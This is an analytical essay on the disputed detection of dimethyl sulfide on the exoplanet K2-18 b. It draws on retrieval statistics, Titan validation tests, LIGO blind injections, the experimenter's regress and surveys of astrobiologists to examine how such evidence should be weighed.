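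In 2019 and 2020, four analyses of Hubble Space Telescope data reported water vapour on K2-18 b. *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres* (Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues, 2025) lists their significances as 3.3, 3.3, 3.6 and 3.9 sigma. Like nearly all the sigmas in the K2-18 b literature, these were converted from Bayes factors.

The earlier evidence for water was a single feature near 1.4 micrometres, in a spectrum that covered only 1.1 to 1.8 micrometres. In 2023 JWST covered 0.9 to 5.2 micrometres, a range in which methane has several bands. The new spectrum showed methane at about 5 sigma and no strong sign of water. Several other teams have since confirmed the methane by processing the data themselves, which makes the identification about as secure as a remote one can be.

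The agreement between the four analyses correctly showed that the feature was in the data, but they wrongly attributed it to water. Water and methane absorb at similar wavelengths in Hubble's narrow range, and repeating the analysis could not add the missing wavelengths. All four analyses also used the same kind of model comparison, and one left methane out of its models, so it could not have identified methane. Welbanks and colleagues suspect that two data points near the short-wavelength edge of the spectrum led some of the others to favour water.

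The four papers were not fully independent either. Luis Welbanks led one of them and co-wrote another with Nikku Madhusudhan and Matthew Nixon. Madhusudhan later led the DMS claim, and Welbanks and Nixon led the best-known critique of it, so people on both sides of the current dispute had made the earlier mistake together.

Some astronomers suspected methane before JWST observed the planet. Fernández-Rodríguez, Morello and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18b and Implications for its Formation* that astronomers had argued for methane in two papers, from 2021 and 2022, using models that calculate an atmosphere from physics instead of letting the fit choose any mixture of gases. Another group proposed that spots on the star had produced the feature in the Hubble spectrum. Methane, the correct explanation, was therefore one of three already in print,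 but the Hubble data could not distinguish between them.

### From a hint to three sigma

The 2023 JWST data also gave the first hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS). Madhusudhan's team at the University of Cambridge, which had led the observations, reported methane at 5 sigma, carbon dioxide at 3 sigma and "potential signs" of DMS. On Earth, DMS comes mainly from marine plankton. *A Comprehensive Reanalysis of K2-18 b's JWST NIRISS+NIRSpec Transmission Spectrum* (Schmidt, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports that life on a hycean K2-18 b would have to release about 20 times as much DMS as Earth's marine life does for JWST to detect the gas.

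The hint of DMS depended on how the team joined two pieces of spectrum. Two instruments had recorded different wavelengths during separate transits, in January and June 2023, so one piece might sit slightly too high relative to the other. Analysts can correct for this with an offset, which lets the fit shift one piece up or down. The evidence for DMS reached 2.4 sigma without an offset, but only about 1 sigma in the team's preferred version, which included one.

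In April 2024 the team observed another transit with MIRI, JWST's mid-infrared instrument. MIRI covers about 5 to 12 micrometres, where DMS has several strong bands, and it uses a single detector, so the team did not have to join data from separate detectors. *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules* (Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team arrived at its model. The team began with 20 gases, and only dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), a close relative of DMS that is also a possible sign of life, stood out. When the team removed DMDS, DMS stood out instead, and when it removed both, none of the remaining gases did.

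The team then reduced the model to methane, carbon dioxide, DMS and DMDS. In 2025 the team reported that this model predicted the data better than one with only methane and carbon dioxide, at 2.9 to 3.4 sigma. It claimed evidence for "DMS and/or DMDS" because the two gases absorb at wavelengths too similar to tell them apart in the data.

One weakness of this procedure is that the team used the same spectrum to pick the two most promising gases out of 20 and then to measure the strength of the evidence for them. The final comparison does not account for the other gases that could have been picked.

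### How the choice of models sets the significance

Welbanks and colleagues object more broadly that the statistical significance of a gas's detection depends on what else the analyst put in the models. Exoplanet researchers originally meant to start from a model containing every reasonable gas and remove one gas at a time. A gas would then count as detected only if no other gas in the model could explain the same signal.

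Nobody can build such a complete model. With 10 candidate gases, each of which a model can include or leave out, there are

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible models, and the number of pairs to compare is

$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}023}{2} = 523{,}776.$$

Only $2^9 = 512$ of those pairs isolate DMS, because the two models must be identical except for DMS, and each of the other nine gases can be included or left out. Each pair can give a different significance for DMS, and a paper typically reports only a few of them. In practice the number of possible models is much larger, because laboratories have measured the absorption of hundreds of molecules. With just 20 gases, there are more than a million models.

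Welbanks and colleagues rebuilt the four-gas model and got 3.0 sigma for DMS and DMDS together, close to the original result. Then, using the original team's published numbers, they removed one gas at a time. In one version of the data, removing DMS alone made no difference (ln B = 0.00), because DMDS could account for the same signal. Removing DMDS alone gave ln B = 0.95, and removing both gave 3.80. The data favoured having at least one of the two gases but did not support a claim that DMS in particular was present.

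They also tested whether other gases would fit the data as well as DMS and DMDS. They added 90 other gases, nearly all hydrocarbons (compounds of carbon and hydrogen), one at a time to the basic model of methane and carbon dioxide. All 90 improved the fit, 59 of them by 2 sigma or more. Propyne improved it the most, by 3.1 sigma, slightly more than DMS and DMDS combined. Propyne is not considered a sign of life, and it exists on all four giant planets of the solar system and on Saturn's moon Titan.

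Finally, they fitted a model with 21 gases and removed each in turn. No gas reached 2 sigma. These are some of the results from Welbanks and colleagues for the same observation:

| Gas tested | Other gases in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DMS and DMDS | Methane, carbon dioxide | 3.0 sigma in favour |
| Propyne | Methane, carbon dioxide | 3.1 sigma in favour |
| DMS and DMDS | 19 others | 1.4 sigma in favour |
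| Propyne | 20 others | 1.5 sigma in favour |
| DMS and DMDS | Methane, carbon dioxide, water, propyne, 2-methylpropane | 1.3 sigma against |

DMS alone scored 1.2 sigma in the 21-gas model, which is a Bayes factor of only 1.1.

Welbanks and colleagues conclude that the evidence for DMS disappears once the model allows hydrocarbons such as propyne. They do not claim to have detected propyne. They argue that the 3 sigma results for propyne and DMS are equally weak evidence as long as each depends on leaving the other molecule out of the model.

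The 21-gas result does not count against DMS. If eight gases can each explain the same bump in a spectrum, removing one hardly worsens the fit, because the other seven can still explain the bump. This would happen even if the removed gas had caused it. It would be more informative to add an artificial DMS signal to a simulated spectrum as noisy as the real one and see whether the model could recover it.

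### The search through 661 molecules

Madhusudhan's group replied with a much larger search, in which Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues tested 661 molecules, including industrial chemicals that nobody expects to find on K2-18 b. They added each molecule in turn to a model atmosphere containing methane and carbon dioxide. To pass, a molecule needed ln B of at least 2.0, or odds of about 7 to 1, in both of the team's versions of the MIRI spectrum and with three different retrieval programs. Eight molecules passed, including DMS, propyne and chloroethane, but DMDS, the other molecule in the 2025 claim, did not.

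The group then tested the leading candidates against the 2023 near-infrared data. With no offset between the instruments, only DMS passed with all three programs, scoring 2.8 to 3.0. Methacrylonitrile, a toxic compound used to make polymers, came second, passing with two. Propyne scored 1.0 or less. With an offset, no molecule passed, and the DMS score fell to between 0.4 and 0.8.

Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues state this dependence and describe the no-offset figures as upper bounds. The near-infrared round is a weaker test of DMS than it appears, because the same data, also without an offset, produced the 2023 hint that made DMS a candidate. DMS passing this round mostly repeats that earlier result, though the round does give new information about the other molecules, most of which fit those data poorly.

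The group lowered the threshold for "moderate" evidence from the usual 2.5 to 2.0 because its estimates varied by up to about 0.5. That is sensible for drawing up a list of candidates, where the aim is to miss nothing. But at 2.5, DMS would have failed in the mid-infrared, where its lowest score was exactly 2.0, and chloroethane would have been the only candidate left.

The best argument for DMS is that a hint of it was reported in 2023, before anyone saw the mid-infrared data. It then ranked among the top eight of 661 molecules, which a molecule picked at random would do about 1% of the time. That figure makes the evidence for DMS look stronger than it is, because the molecules' scores are not independent. Molecules that contain the same groups of atoms absorb at the same wavelengths, so a chance bump in the right place would raise the scores of a whole family of them. The group acknowledges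 that testing hundreds of molecules will produce some good scores by luck, and that it has not yet calculated how far this offsets the agreement between data sets.

In their reply, Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues also defend using models with few gases. Every gas that does not improve the fit tends to lower a model's score, just as wider parameter ranges do. The original four-gas model beat the 20-gas model by about 2 sigma for this reason. They add that the MIRI spectrum is about as informative as the best Hubble spectra, which astronomers routinely fitted with only a few gases. They argue that a model with too many gases will understate the evidence for each.

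Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A small model can test whether the data require an absorber besides methane and carbon dioxide, but it cannot identify that absorber if plausible rivals are left out. The group's larger model, with 17 gases, was favored over methane and carbon dioxide alone by ln B = 1.9 in one version of the MIRI data and 2.2 in the other, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 and 9 to 1. If someone started at even odds that an extra absorber was present and divided the resulting probability equally among the eight molecules that passed, DMS would get about 11%. The equal split is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how modest evidence for an extra absorber becomes weak evidence for any one gas.

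### Whether surprising gases should face a stricter test

Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues also complain of a double standard. Astronomers accepted quartz clouds on the hot giant planet WASP-17 b at 2.6 sigma, water on HD 219666 b at 2.9 sigma, and sulfur dioxide in the MIRI spectrum of WASP-39 b at 2.5 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the analysis. These studies also used small models, but none provoked a comparable argument. The group asks for the same standard of evidence for every gas.

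A stricter standard is justified for a claim that was less likely to begin with. Other JWST instruments had already found sulfur dioxide on WASP-39 b at shorter wavelengths, so finding it again was hardly surprising. The only earlier support for DMS was the 2023 hint, and no one has found it in the atmosphere of another planet.

The number of gases that could explain the signal is another good reason to require more evidence. If only one or two plausible gases absorb at a given wavelength, a modest signal may be enough to identify the gas. But on a cool planet rich in methane, sunlight can produce many hydrocarbons whose bands overlap with those of dimethyl sulfide, so it takes more evidence to single one out, whether or not the gas has anything to do with life.

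Neither reason justifies a looser procedure for ordinary gases. The Hubble signal for water was stronger than most of the examples on the group's list, and water was an unremarkable gas to find, but the identification was still wrong. If small models and 3 sigma are not good enough for DMS, some of the accepted detections should probably be re-examined. It would be fairer to apply the same tests to every gas, search equally hard for rival explanations, and then factor in the prior odds at the end.

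Astrobiologists had listed DMS as a promising sign of life for two decades. In 2025, after the first hint of it on K2-18 b, Seager and colleagues argued that it was no longer a robust sign, because researchers had found it in a comet and in interstellar space and had made it in the laboratory without life. Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues reply that the laboratory experiment closest to conditions on K2-18 b made 0.05 parts per million, at least 200 times less than the amount inferred for the planet. They also note that methanol stayed on Seager's list even though lifeless processes produce more than 10% of Earth's supply.

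The comet and interstellar findings were new, so revising the list was reasonable. But critics who tighten the criteria only after a claim appears will look as if they did it to reject that claim. Setting the criteria before the observations would protect both sides from that suspicion.

### Other reductions and new observations

The results depend on how the data are reduced as well as on the choice of gases. Schmidt and colleagues processed the 2023 near-infrared data in 60 ways and ran more than 250 retrievals. They confirmed methane at about 4 sigma but found no reliable evidence for carbon dioxide or DMS. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues made 12 versions of the spectrum. Methane exceeded 4 sigma in all of them, carbon dioxide typically reached about 2 sigma, and the evidence for DMS disappeared in the most complete models.

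New observations then partly vindicated the original team. Hu and colleagues observed further transits in the near-infrared and found carbon dioxide at 3.7 sigma, according to Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues. Schmidt's team may have been right that the earlier data could not establish carbon dioxide, but the gas does seem to be there. Finding insufficient evidence for a gas does not show that it is absent. For DMS, Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues report that the new data gave at most ln B = 2.3, even with offsets between the detectors. This is some evidence for DMS, but weaker than the evidence for carbon dioxide.

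The mid-infrared spectrum is much noisier. Taylor tested whether it contains any features and found that a flat line fits it well. Models with bumps did better by 2 sigma at most. Stevenson and colleagues processed the same observation in several ways and found that the result depended heavily on how they grouped neighbouring wavelengths. With their preferred grouping, 87.5% of their retrievals did not favour DMS or DMDS. They attribute the apparent features to instrument noise that is correlated between wavelengths.

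Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, fitted the near- and mid-infrared data together. They found that adding DMS and DMDS to the model lowered the log evidence by 0.3 with the original team's spectra and raised it by 2.1 and 2.3 with their own two versions. They require an increase of 5 for a detection, and they suspect that even their positive values are inflated because their basic model left out most hydrocarbons.

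They also found that the bumps in the mid-infrared spectrum are much larger than those at shorter wavelengths. To produce them, the planet's upper atmosphere would have to be swollen and hotter than the starlight it receives can explain or the near-infrared data allow. This objection is one of the most useful in the debate because it does not depend on which gases a model includes.

More data would help, but slowly. Luque and colleagues simulated further MIRI observations, assuming that their best-fitting model with DMS and DMDS was correct. They needed 26 transits on average to rule out a flat line at 3 sigma, though the number varied widely with the noise. JWST can usually observe only three transits of K2-18 b a year, so this would take more than eight years. Ruling out a flat line would show only that the spectrum has features, not which gas makes them.

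Laboratories have measured DMS absorption only at pressures far higher than those in the part of the atmosphere that JWST probes. All these teams use the same measurements, so any error in them affects every analysis, and reprocessing the JWST data cannot remove it.

### Other planets as controls

In September 2026, Madhusudhan's group compared K2-18 b with nine other planets that MIRI had observed in transit (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026, *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*). Two of them, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c, are also temperate sub-Neptunes. The other seven are too hot or too large to be habitable, so they can serve as controls. If the instrument had created the features in K2-18 b's spectrum, similar features should appear in the spectra of all kinds of planets. If the features were random noise, they should not match those of any other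 planet.

The spectrum of K2-18 b resembled those of the two other temperate sub-Neptunes. Chance would produce a match this close about 2% of the time for TOI-270 d and 3% for TOI-732 c. None of the three resembled the controls. The group then searched for about 160 molecules, one at a time, and found that complex molecules improved the fit for the three temperate planets but not for the others. The group concludes that the features probably come from molecules in the atmospheres.

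This comparison is a better test than another search through the K2-18 b data because it could have counted against the claim. But all the spectra of TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c came from JExoRES and JexoPipe, the two data-reduction programs behind the original claim, and none of the seven controls went through either. A processing artifact could therefore make the three temperate planets look alike and different from the controls. Running the controls through the same two programs would test this.

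The controls also produced a mistaken result. On WASP-17 b, sulfuryl chloride, a chemical nobody has ever found in nature, passed the threshold in both versions of the data, with ln B of 2.8 to 3.0. Binet and colleagues think silicate clouds are the more likely cause, but their basic model for the planet did not include such clouds, so the fit favored the closest match among the available molecules. On WASP-39 b, six spurious candidates reached the threshold in at least one version of the data, and all of them faded once the model included sulfur dioxide. These results from the claimants' own group illustrate Welbanks's objection.

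For K2-18 b, the survey used five versions of the MIRI spectrum, two from the original team and three from Luque and colleagues. Only chloroethane, DMS and diethyl sulfide passed in all five; propyne did not. DMS did no better than the other two gases that passed, and the survey tested molecules only one at a time, so a mixture could fit as well or better.

The scores also varied widely between versions of the same observation. A hydrocarbon called 2-butene scored ln B = 9.7 (odds of about 16,000 to 1) in one of Luque's spectra and as low as 1.1 (3 to 1) in another version. Since processing choices can change the odds by a factor of thousands, a Bayes factor from any single version is a poor measure of how certain the identification is.

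If the three temperate planets do share some extra absorption, chemistry common to cool, hydrogen-rich atmospheres could produce it on all three, so life is not the obvious explanation. No single molecule passed in every spectrum of all three planets, and DMS did not pass on either planet other than K2-18 b.

Of the ten planets, only TOI-270 d has another MIRI transit scheduled. JWST is also due to observe three more temperate sub-Neptunes with the same instrument. Those spectra would be a fairer test than the existing ones if astronomers wrote down beforehand which features they expected, and if teams outside Cambridge also processed the data.

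## Tests on known cases, and surveys of experts

Astronomers have no known answer for what the atmosphere of the planet K2-18 b contains, but they can run the same kind of analysis on a world whose atmosphere is known and check the result. They can also add an artificial signal to their own data and see whether they find it, or survey a large number of experts. How well each method substitutes for the missing answer depends on how closely it resembles the real case.

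### Titan as an exoplanet

Saturn's moon Titan has a hazy atmosphere of nitrogen and methane, with traces of many other hydrocarbons. The Huygens probe measured some of these gases directly as it descended in 2005. The Cassini orbiter recorded sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere, much as starlight passes through a planet's atmosphere during a transit. Astronomers can therefore analyse the Cassini data as if Titan were an exoplanet and check their results against the Huygens measurements.

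Niraula, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *The Detection-vs-Retrieval Challenge*, did this with four Cassini spectra from flybys in 2006, 2009 and 2011. The spectra cover 0.88 to 5 micrometres, with a precision that exoplanet observations have not yet reached. The team ran retrievals with 25 lists of gases. Every list included methane, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and nitrogen, plus some combination of ethane, propane, acetylene, ethylene, diacetylene and a heavy form of methane.

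Four of the lists, which had neither ethane nor propane, failed visibly. Their mismatches in the apparent height of the atmosphere were about 50 km, against about 5 km for the others. The remaining 21 fitted about equally well, so the data gave no reason to prefer one over another. But their methane estimates differed by a factor of about 3, and by nearly 6 at the extremes. Their temperature estimates also differed by up to 20°C.

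The cause is a band near 3.3 micrometres, where the bonds between carbon and hydrogen stretch. Hundreds of hydrocarbons absorb there, and so do DMS and DMDS. If $x_i$ is the amount of each gas and $k_i$ is how strongly it absorbs, the data roughly fix only the sum:

$$x_1k_1 + x_2k_2 + x_3k_3 + \dots \approx \text{constant}.$$

If an analyst leaves propane out, the retrieval attributes its absorption to the gases still on the list and overestimates their amounts. A dispute about a trace gas can therefore affect the estimates for gases that nobody disputes. Methane is present on Titan and was on all 25 lists, yet its estimated amount depended on which minor gases the analysts had listed with it. Astronomers use such amounts to work out what kind of planet they are looking at.

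The method also got a good deal right. It found methane, ethane and propane in all four spectra, and most of the amounts agreed with the known values to within 2 sigma. Carbon dioxide was off, and acetylene was 3 sigma too high. Niraula and colleagues attribute the acetylene error to their assumption that gases mix evenly, since acetylene forms high in the atmosphere, where this kind of observation is most sensitive. They also identified nitrogen, which leaves no obvious mark on the spectrum, from the scale height of 30.6 km. For Titan's gravity and temperature, that height implies an average molecular mass of 27.8 ± 1.8, consistent with nitrogen's mass of 28.

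The test was limited because the team drew its lists only from gases already known to be on Titan. The analysis could get the amounts wrong, but it could not produce a false detection, which is the main worry about K2-18 b. Adding DMS to some of the lists would have tested that directly. The spectra also stop at 5 micrometres, beyond which the hydrocarbons become somewhat easier to tell apart, so the result is more relevant to the 2023 hint of DMS than to the later mid-infrared claim.

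Passing a test like this once doesn't prove much. *Exploring and Validating Exoplanet Atmospheric Retrievals with Solar System Analog Observations* (2022) had already reported amounts for Titan that roughly matched the orbiter's, with uncertainties of less than a factor of 3. Niraula and colleagues found that changing the list of gases could, on its own, change the methane estimate by about that much. A failure is more informative, because if the choice of gases biases the answer with data this good and an atmosphere this familiar, astronomers have little reason to expect better from a faint spectrum of an unfamiliar planet.

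Researchers can also use Titan to test new methods. Niraula and colleagues think that telling hydrocarbons apart will probably take much higher-resolution spectra, and *Detection of hydrocarbons in Titan using high-resolution cross-correlation spectroscopy* (2026) applies a high-resolution technique to Titan.

### Planting a signal

Few atmospheres are known this well. But analysts can create as many test cases as they like by adding artificial signals to their data and trying to recover them, as the JCMT-Venus team did. They can repeat this with weaker and weaker signals to find out how strong a real one would have to be to be detected.

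Injection tests measure how often a method misses a signal, but not how often it finds one that isn't there. Thompson measured the rate of false detections for Venus by sliding the fit along the spectrum. A method needs both tests, because a program that reported DMS in every spectrum would recover every planted DMS signal.

In *Spectral Analysis and Atmospheric Retrieval of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Mini-Neptunes*, Lobodenko, Kozak and Cockell added four gases to model spectra of K2-18 b and two other planets, using JWST's real measurement errors. On K2-18 b and TOI-270 d, most of the gases had to reach hundreds to thousands of parts per million to be detected at 3 sigma. Phosphine was the hardest to detect. The threshold for ammonia on TOI-270 d was 380 to 790 parts per million, depending on the clouds, but the estimate from a published retrieval was 148, with a range of about 25 to 480.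 The researchers count this as support for their method, because the published detection was marginal.

They describe the thresholds as rough, and they are probably optimistic too, because the test held the temperature and the other gases fixed. That ruled out the possibility that another gas with a similar signal could explain the data. The test measures whether a gas's signal would rise above the noise, which is easier than identifying the gas.

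### The sealed envelope at LIGO

Physicists at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, test their searches by planting artificial signals. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from violent events such as the merger of two black holes. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes three kinds of test. In a software injection, analysts add a signal to recorded data, and can repeat this many times to measure how sensitive a search is. In a hardware injection, they move the detector's mirrors as a wave would. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, call this an end-to-end test because the signal passes through the whole instrument as well as the software. A blind injection is a hardware injection that the organisers keep secret from the analysts until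 the analysis is finished. The organisers may plant several signals or none.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that, in an early round, the organisers happened to plant a signal while the ground was shaking at one of the sites. A data-quality rule threw out that stretch of data, so the signal never reached the final list of events. The team had meant to go back through the discarded candidates, but the organisers revealed the answer first, so nobody learned whether that second look would have found the signal under blind conditions.

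In September 2010 the detectors picked up a rising chirp, the pattern physicists expect from two dense objects spiralling together. According to LIGO's account, the scientists named it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They asked other telescopes to look for an afterglow, but none was found. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They also looked for an instrumental cause that could affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart at the same moment, and the only plausible one was a blind injection. They wrote a paper on the first direct detection of gravitational waves, a committee checked it, and the members voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce. In March 2011 they opened the envelope in front of 300 people and learned that the signal was a blind injection.

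The analysts had passed the test because they found the signal in the data. The figure of once in 7,000 years may well have been accurate, but it covered only false alarms caused by noise, and there had been no merger. If the scientists hadn't known that somebody might be planting signals, ruling out every natural fault they could think of would have led them to a false discovery.

The answer key was also wrong. The analysts had inferred two black holes, while the organisers had meant to plant a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours they traced the mismatch to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. Once they allowed for these bugs, the analysis gave the right values, which is reassuring, although everyone already knew those values by then.

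According to a LIGO technical note, blind injections exist partly to test the human side of a detection. A speaker from LIGO (2017) thought this was the genius of the exercise, because it made people who longed for a Nobel Prize consider that the event might be fake, and made those who assumed it was fake consider that they might be throwing the prize away. The secrecy rests on trust, since any member willing to break the rules could look up the injections. The exercise also takes a lot of time. Physicists spent 18 months arguing over an earlier event that they knew might be an injection, the sociologist Harry Collins recalled in an interview (2011).

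### The experimenter's regress

Collins had been studying these physicists since 1972, and he doubted that a planted signal could settle an argument about a real one. His main example was Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who said in 1969 that gravitational waves were shaking his large aluminium bars about seven times a day. That was around 1,000 times more than theory allowed. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing.

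Collins asked how anyone could tell whose detector worked. A good detector finds gravitational waves if they are there and nothing if they are not. But to know whether they are there, physicists need a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It doesn't arise when people can check the outcome some other way. Researchers who build a certain kind of laser know it works when it vaporises concrete. Without such a check, the physicists he interviewed fell back on other grounds. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists several, including the experimenter's reputation, personality, university and nationality.

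Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher at the University of Colorado, replies that calibration breaks the circle. He makes this case in *Experiment in Physics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Slobodan Perovic. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and they found no waves when they ran Weber's method on their own data. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had once reported coincidences in data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good scientific reasons, though they followed no formal rule.

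Collins replies that calibration assumes the substitute signal acts on the detector as the real one would. The critics used an electrical pulse at one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar at once. On his website, Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the test. He also denies ever having called the critics irrational. Franklin grants that the question is fair but considers the case unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that physicists can usually see that a substitute signal is adequate, and put considerable effort into checking when they can't.

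Sometimes researchers can test the objection itself. Weber had suggested that a passing wave might release energy stored in the bar and so amplify itself. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* recounts that Ronald Drever's group fed pulses too weak to detect into a bar for two months to see whether any would grow, and none did. A determined defender could still have said that only real gravitational waves trigger the effect, but the only evidence for that special property would have been Weber's own results.

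Franklin is more convincing about Weber, but Collins's point matters more for exoplanets. At LIGO, a well-tested theory predicts how a wave moves the mirrors, so pushing them the same way is a close substitute for a real wave. No comparable theory predicts what the air of K2-18 b is like. Astronomers disagree about whether Titan, which is cold, small and rich in nitrogen, is a fair stand-in for K2-18 b, a much larger and warmer planet with a hydrogen atmosphere. AI developers face a similar doubt when they train a model on easy tasks and hope it will do well on hard ones.

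### What astrobiologists believe

In Collins's view, such disputes end when the scientific community reaches agreement. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, has tried to measure how much scientists agree about life beyond Earth. His team emailed people who had published in one of three astrobiology journals in the past ten years or had spoken at the field's main conference.

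In 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues first asked 1,176 astrobiologists whether extraterrestrial life is likely to exist, in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. About 44% (521) replied. Of these, 86.6% agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere, and fewer than 2% disagreed. Agreement fell to 67.4% for complex life and 58.2% for intelligent life, though somewhat fewer people answered those questions.

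The team had also registered a plan to survey the field after the next big announcement, and 2025 brought two of them. In April it was DMS on K2-18 b, and in September it was the spotted rock on Mars, which NASA calls Cheyava Falls. About a week or two after each, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, asked whether scientists had "probably" found life there:

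| | Life on K2-18 b | Ancient life in the Mars rock |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 496 of 1,270 (39%) | 424 of 1,270 (33%) |
| Strongly agree | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Agree | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |

Astrobiologists clearly found the Martian evidence more persuasive. This comparison is the most useful part of the result because the team asked nearly the same people nearly the same question, so most flaws in the method would affect both surveys alike.

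The team also turned the replies into probabilities, counting "strongly disagree" as 5%, "disagree" as 25%, "neutral" as 50% and so on. The averages were 28.4% for K2-18 b and 40.8% for Mars. These numbers deserve less trust, since about half of each average comes from the neutral replies, and the researchers point out that people may choose "neutral" to avoid speculating. Leaving those replies out lowers the averages to about 20% and 35%. In their supplement, Vickers and colleagues try three other conversions and call the results robust, but all three conversions keep "neutral" at 50%.

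We also can't tell from the replies what people doubted about K2-18 b. Someone who thought the DMS signal was noise and someone who accepted it but suspected lifeless chemistry would both have ticked "disagree". The survey closed on 6 May 2025, when other teams had only begun to publish their reanalyses, so many respondents were probably giving a first impression.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

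Even if everyone accepted that the gas was there, the problem of unconceived alternatives would be a further reason for caution. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Confidence of Life Detection* that ruling out every known non-biological explanation gives little assurance if the search for others has barely begun.

They give several past examples. In the late 1950s the astronomer William Sinton saw dips in the spectrum of Mars and thought plants were extremely likely to be the cause. The dips came from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in Earth's atmosphere. In 2016 geologists reported 3.7-billion-year-old fossil structures in Greenland after ruling out the non-biological causes they considered. Within two years another team proposed that deformation of layered rock had made the shapes, though the original team still defends its claim. It once seemed impossible for oxygen to build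 up in a planet's atmosphere without life, but chemists now know several ways it could happen.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $L$ stand for life on a planet and $E$ for a gas that astronomers have detected there beyond doubt. Let $k$ be the chance that a known process makes the gas on a lifeless planet, and $u$ the chance that an unknown one does. Treating the two chances as separate, Bayes' rule gives

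$$P(L\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid L)\,P(L)}{P(E\mid L)\,P(L)+(k+u)\,(1-P(L))}.$$

Suppose 10% of such planets have life, half of those have the gas, and known processes make it on only 1 lifeless planet in 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of life then depends almost entirely on $u$:

| Chance that an unknown process makes the gas ($u$) | Probability of life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1% | 83% |
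| 5% | 52% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 10% |

Someone who ignores unknown processes is almost certain that the planet has life, but giving those processes even a 5% chance of producing the gas lowers the odds of life to about even. If the chance is 50%, the gas is not evidence of life, because lifeless planets have it as often as living ones do. More telescope time wouldn't help, since the astronomers in this example are already sure the gas is there and are uncertain only about what makes it.

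The obvious objection is that a critic could use this allowance for unknown causes to reject any claim. Setting $u$ at 50% doesn't require the critic to name a process, do an experiment or risk being wrong. Vickers and colleagues accept that such doubt is sometimes unreasonable. In The Conversation's *How to prove you’ve discovered alien life*, Vickers gives the example of a dinosaur skeleton, which we can be confident nothing lifeless would produce. We can be less confident about a particular mixture of gases, because researchers have explored so few of the ways it could form. The allowance should therefore shrink as they explore more of them.

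That principle is sensible, but it doesn't supply a number. Nobody knows whether the list of lifeless processes is half complete, and Vickers and colleagues think the research needed to estimate the probability hasn't been done. History can't provide it either, because their examples are claims that ran into trouble, and there are no confirmed claims of life beyond Earth to compare them with. The examples establish that $u$ isn't zero, but little more.

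The allowance seems fair as long as the critic can say what would reduce it, because a number that no result would change is not a judgement about the evidence. For DMS, laboratory experiments with hydrogen-rich gas mixtures could reduce it, as could a survey of planets too hot for life that found no DMS. *Life on the Edge* (2025) reports that a planet's size, age and distance from its star affect the chance of a false positive, so astronomers can also reduce the allowance by choosing which planets to observe.

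### Agreement among experts who have never been scored

Vickers and colleagues prefer not to assign a number to unknown causes. They suggest using a scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC rates its confidence in a statement by the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Some astrobiologists are warier of unknown causes than others, and Vickers and colleagues hope their doubts will show up as a lack of agreement.

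Surveying experts works only if enough of them are wary. Nobody will dispute a particular claim because of an explanation that nobody has thought of, and Vickers and colleagues admit that the field may lean towards overconfidence. They recommend more contact with historians and philosophers, who know more cautionary tales. That might make experts more careful in general, but it wouldn't tell them which claims to be careful about.

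The team tried the scale on its own 2024 survey and settled on at least moderate confidence that life exists elsewhere. After a reviewer objected that there is effectively no evidence, four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology discussed it for about 20 minutes and scored the evidence at 7 out of 10, counting indirect evidence. The separate evidence score was meant to prevent agreement from being treated as evidence, but this score was also an opinion, from a much smaller group than the one surveyed.

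Another result from 2024 suggests that the 86.6% agreement among astrobiologists has little to do with expertise. The team put the same question to scientists in other fields, and 88.4% of the 534 who replied agreed. Both groups may be relying on a general argument, such as the size of the universe, in which case the number of people who agree adds little support beyond the argument itself.

Later papers can easily omit these caveats. Participants in *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025) read that 58.2% of astrobiology experts think intelligent life likely exists, and that this is "the current consensus". The survey cited for that figure used the word "consensus" only for the existence of basic life, and warned against high confidence even about that.

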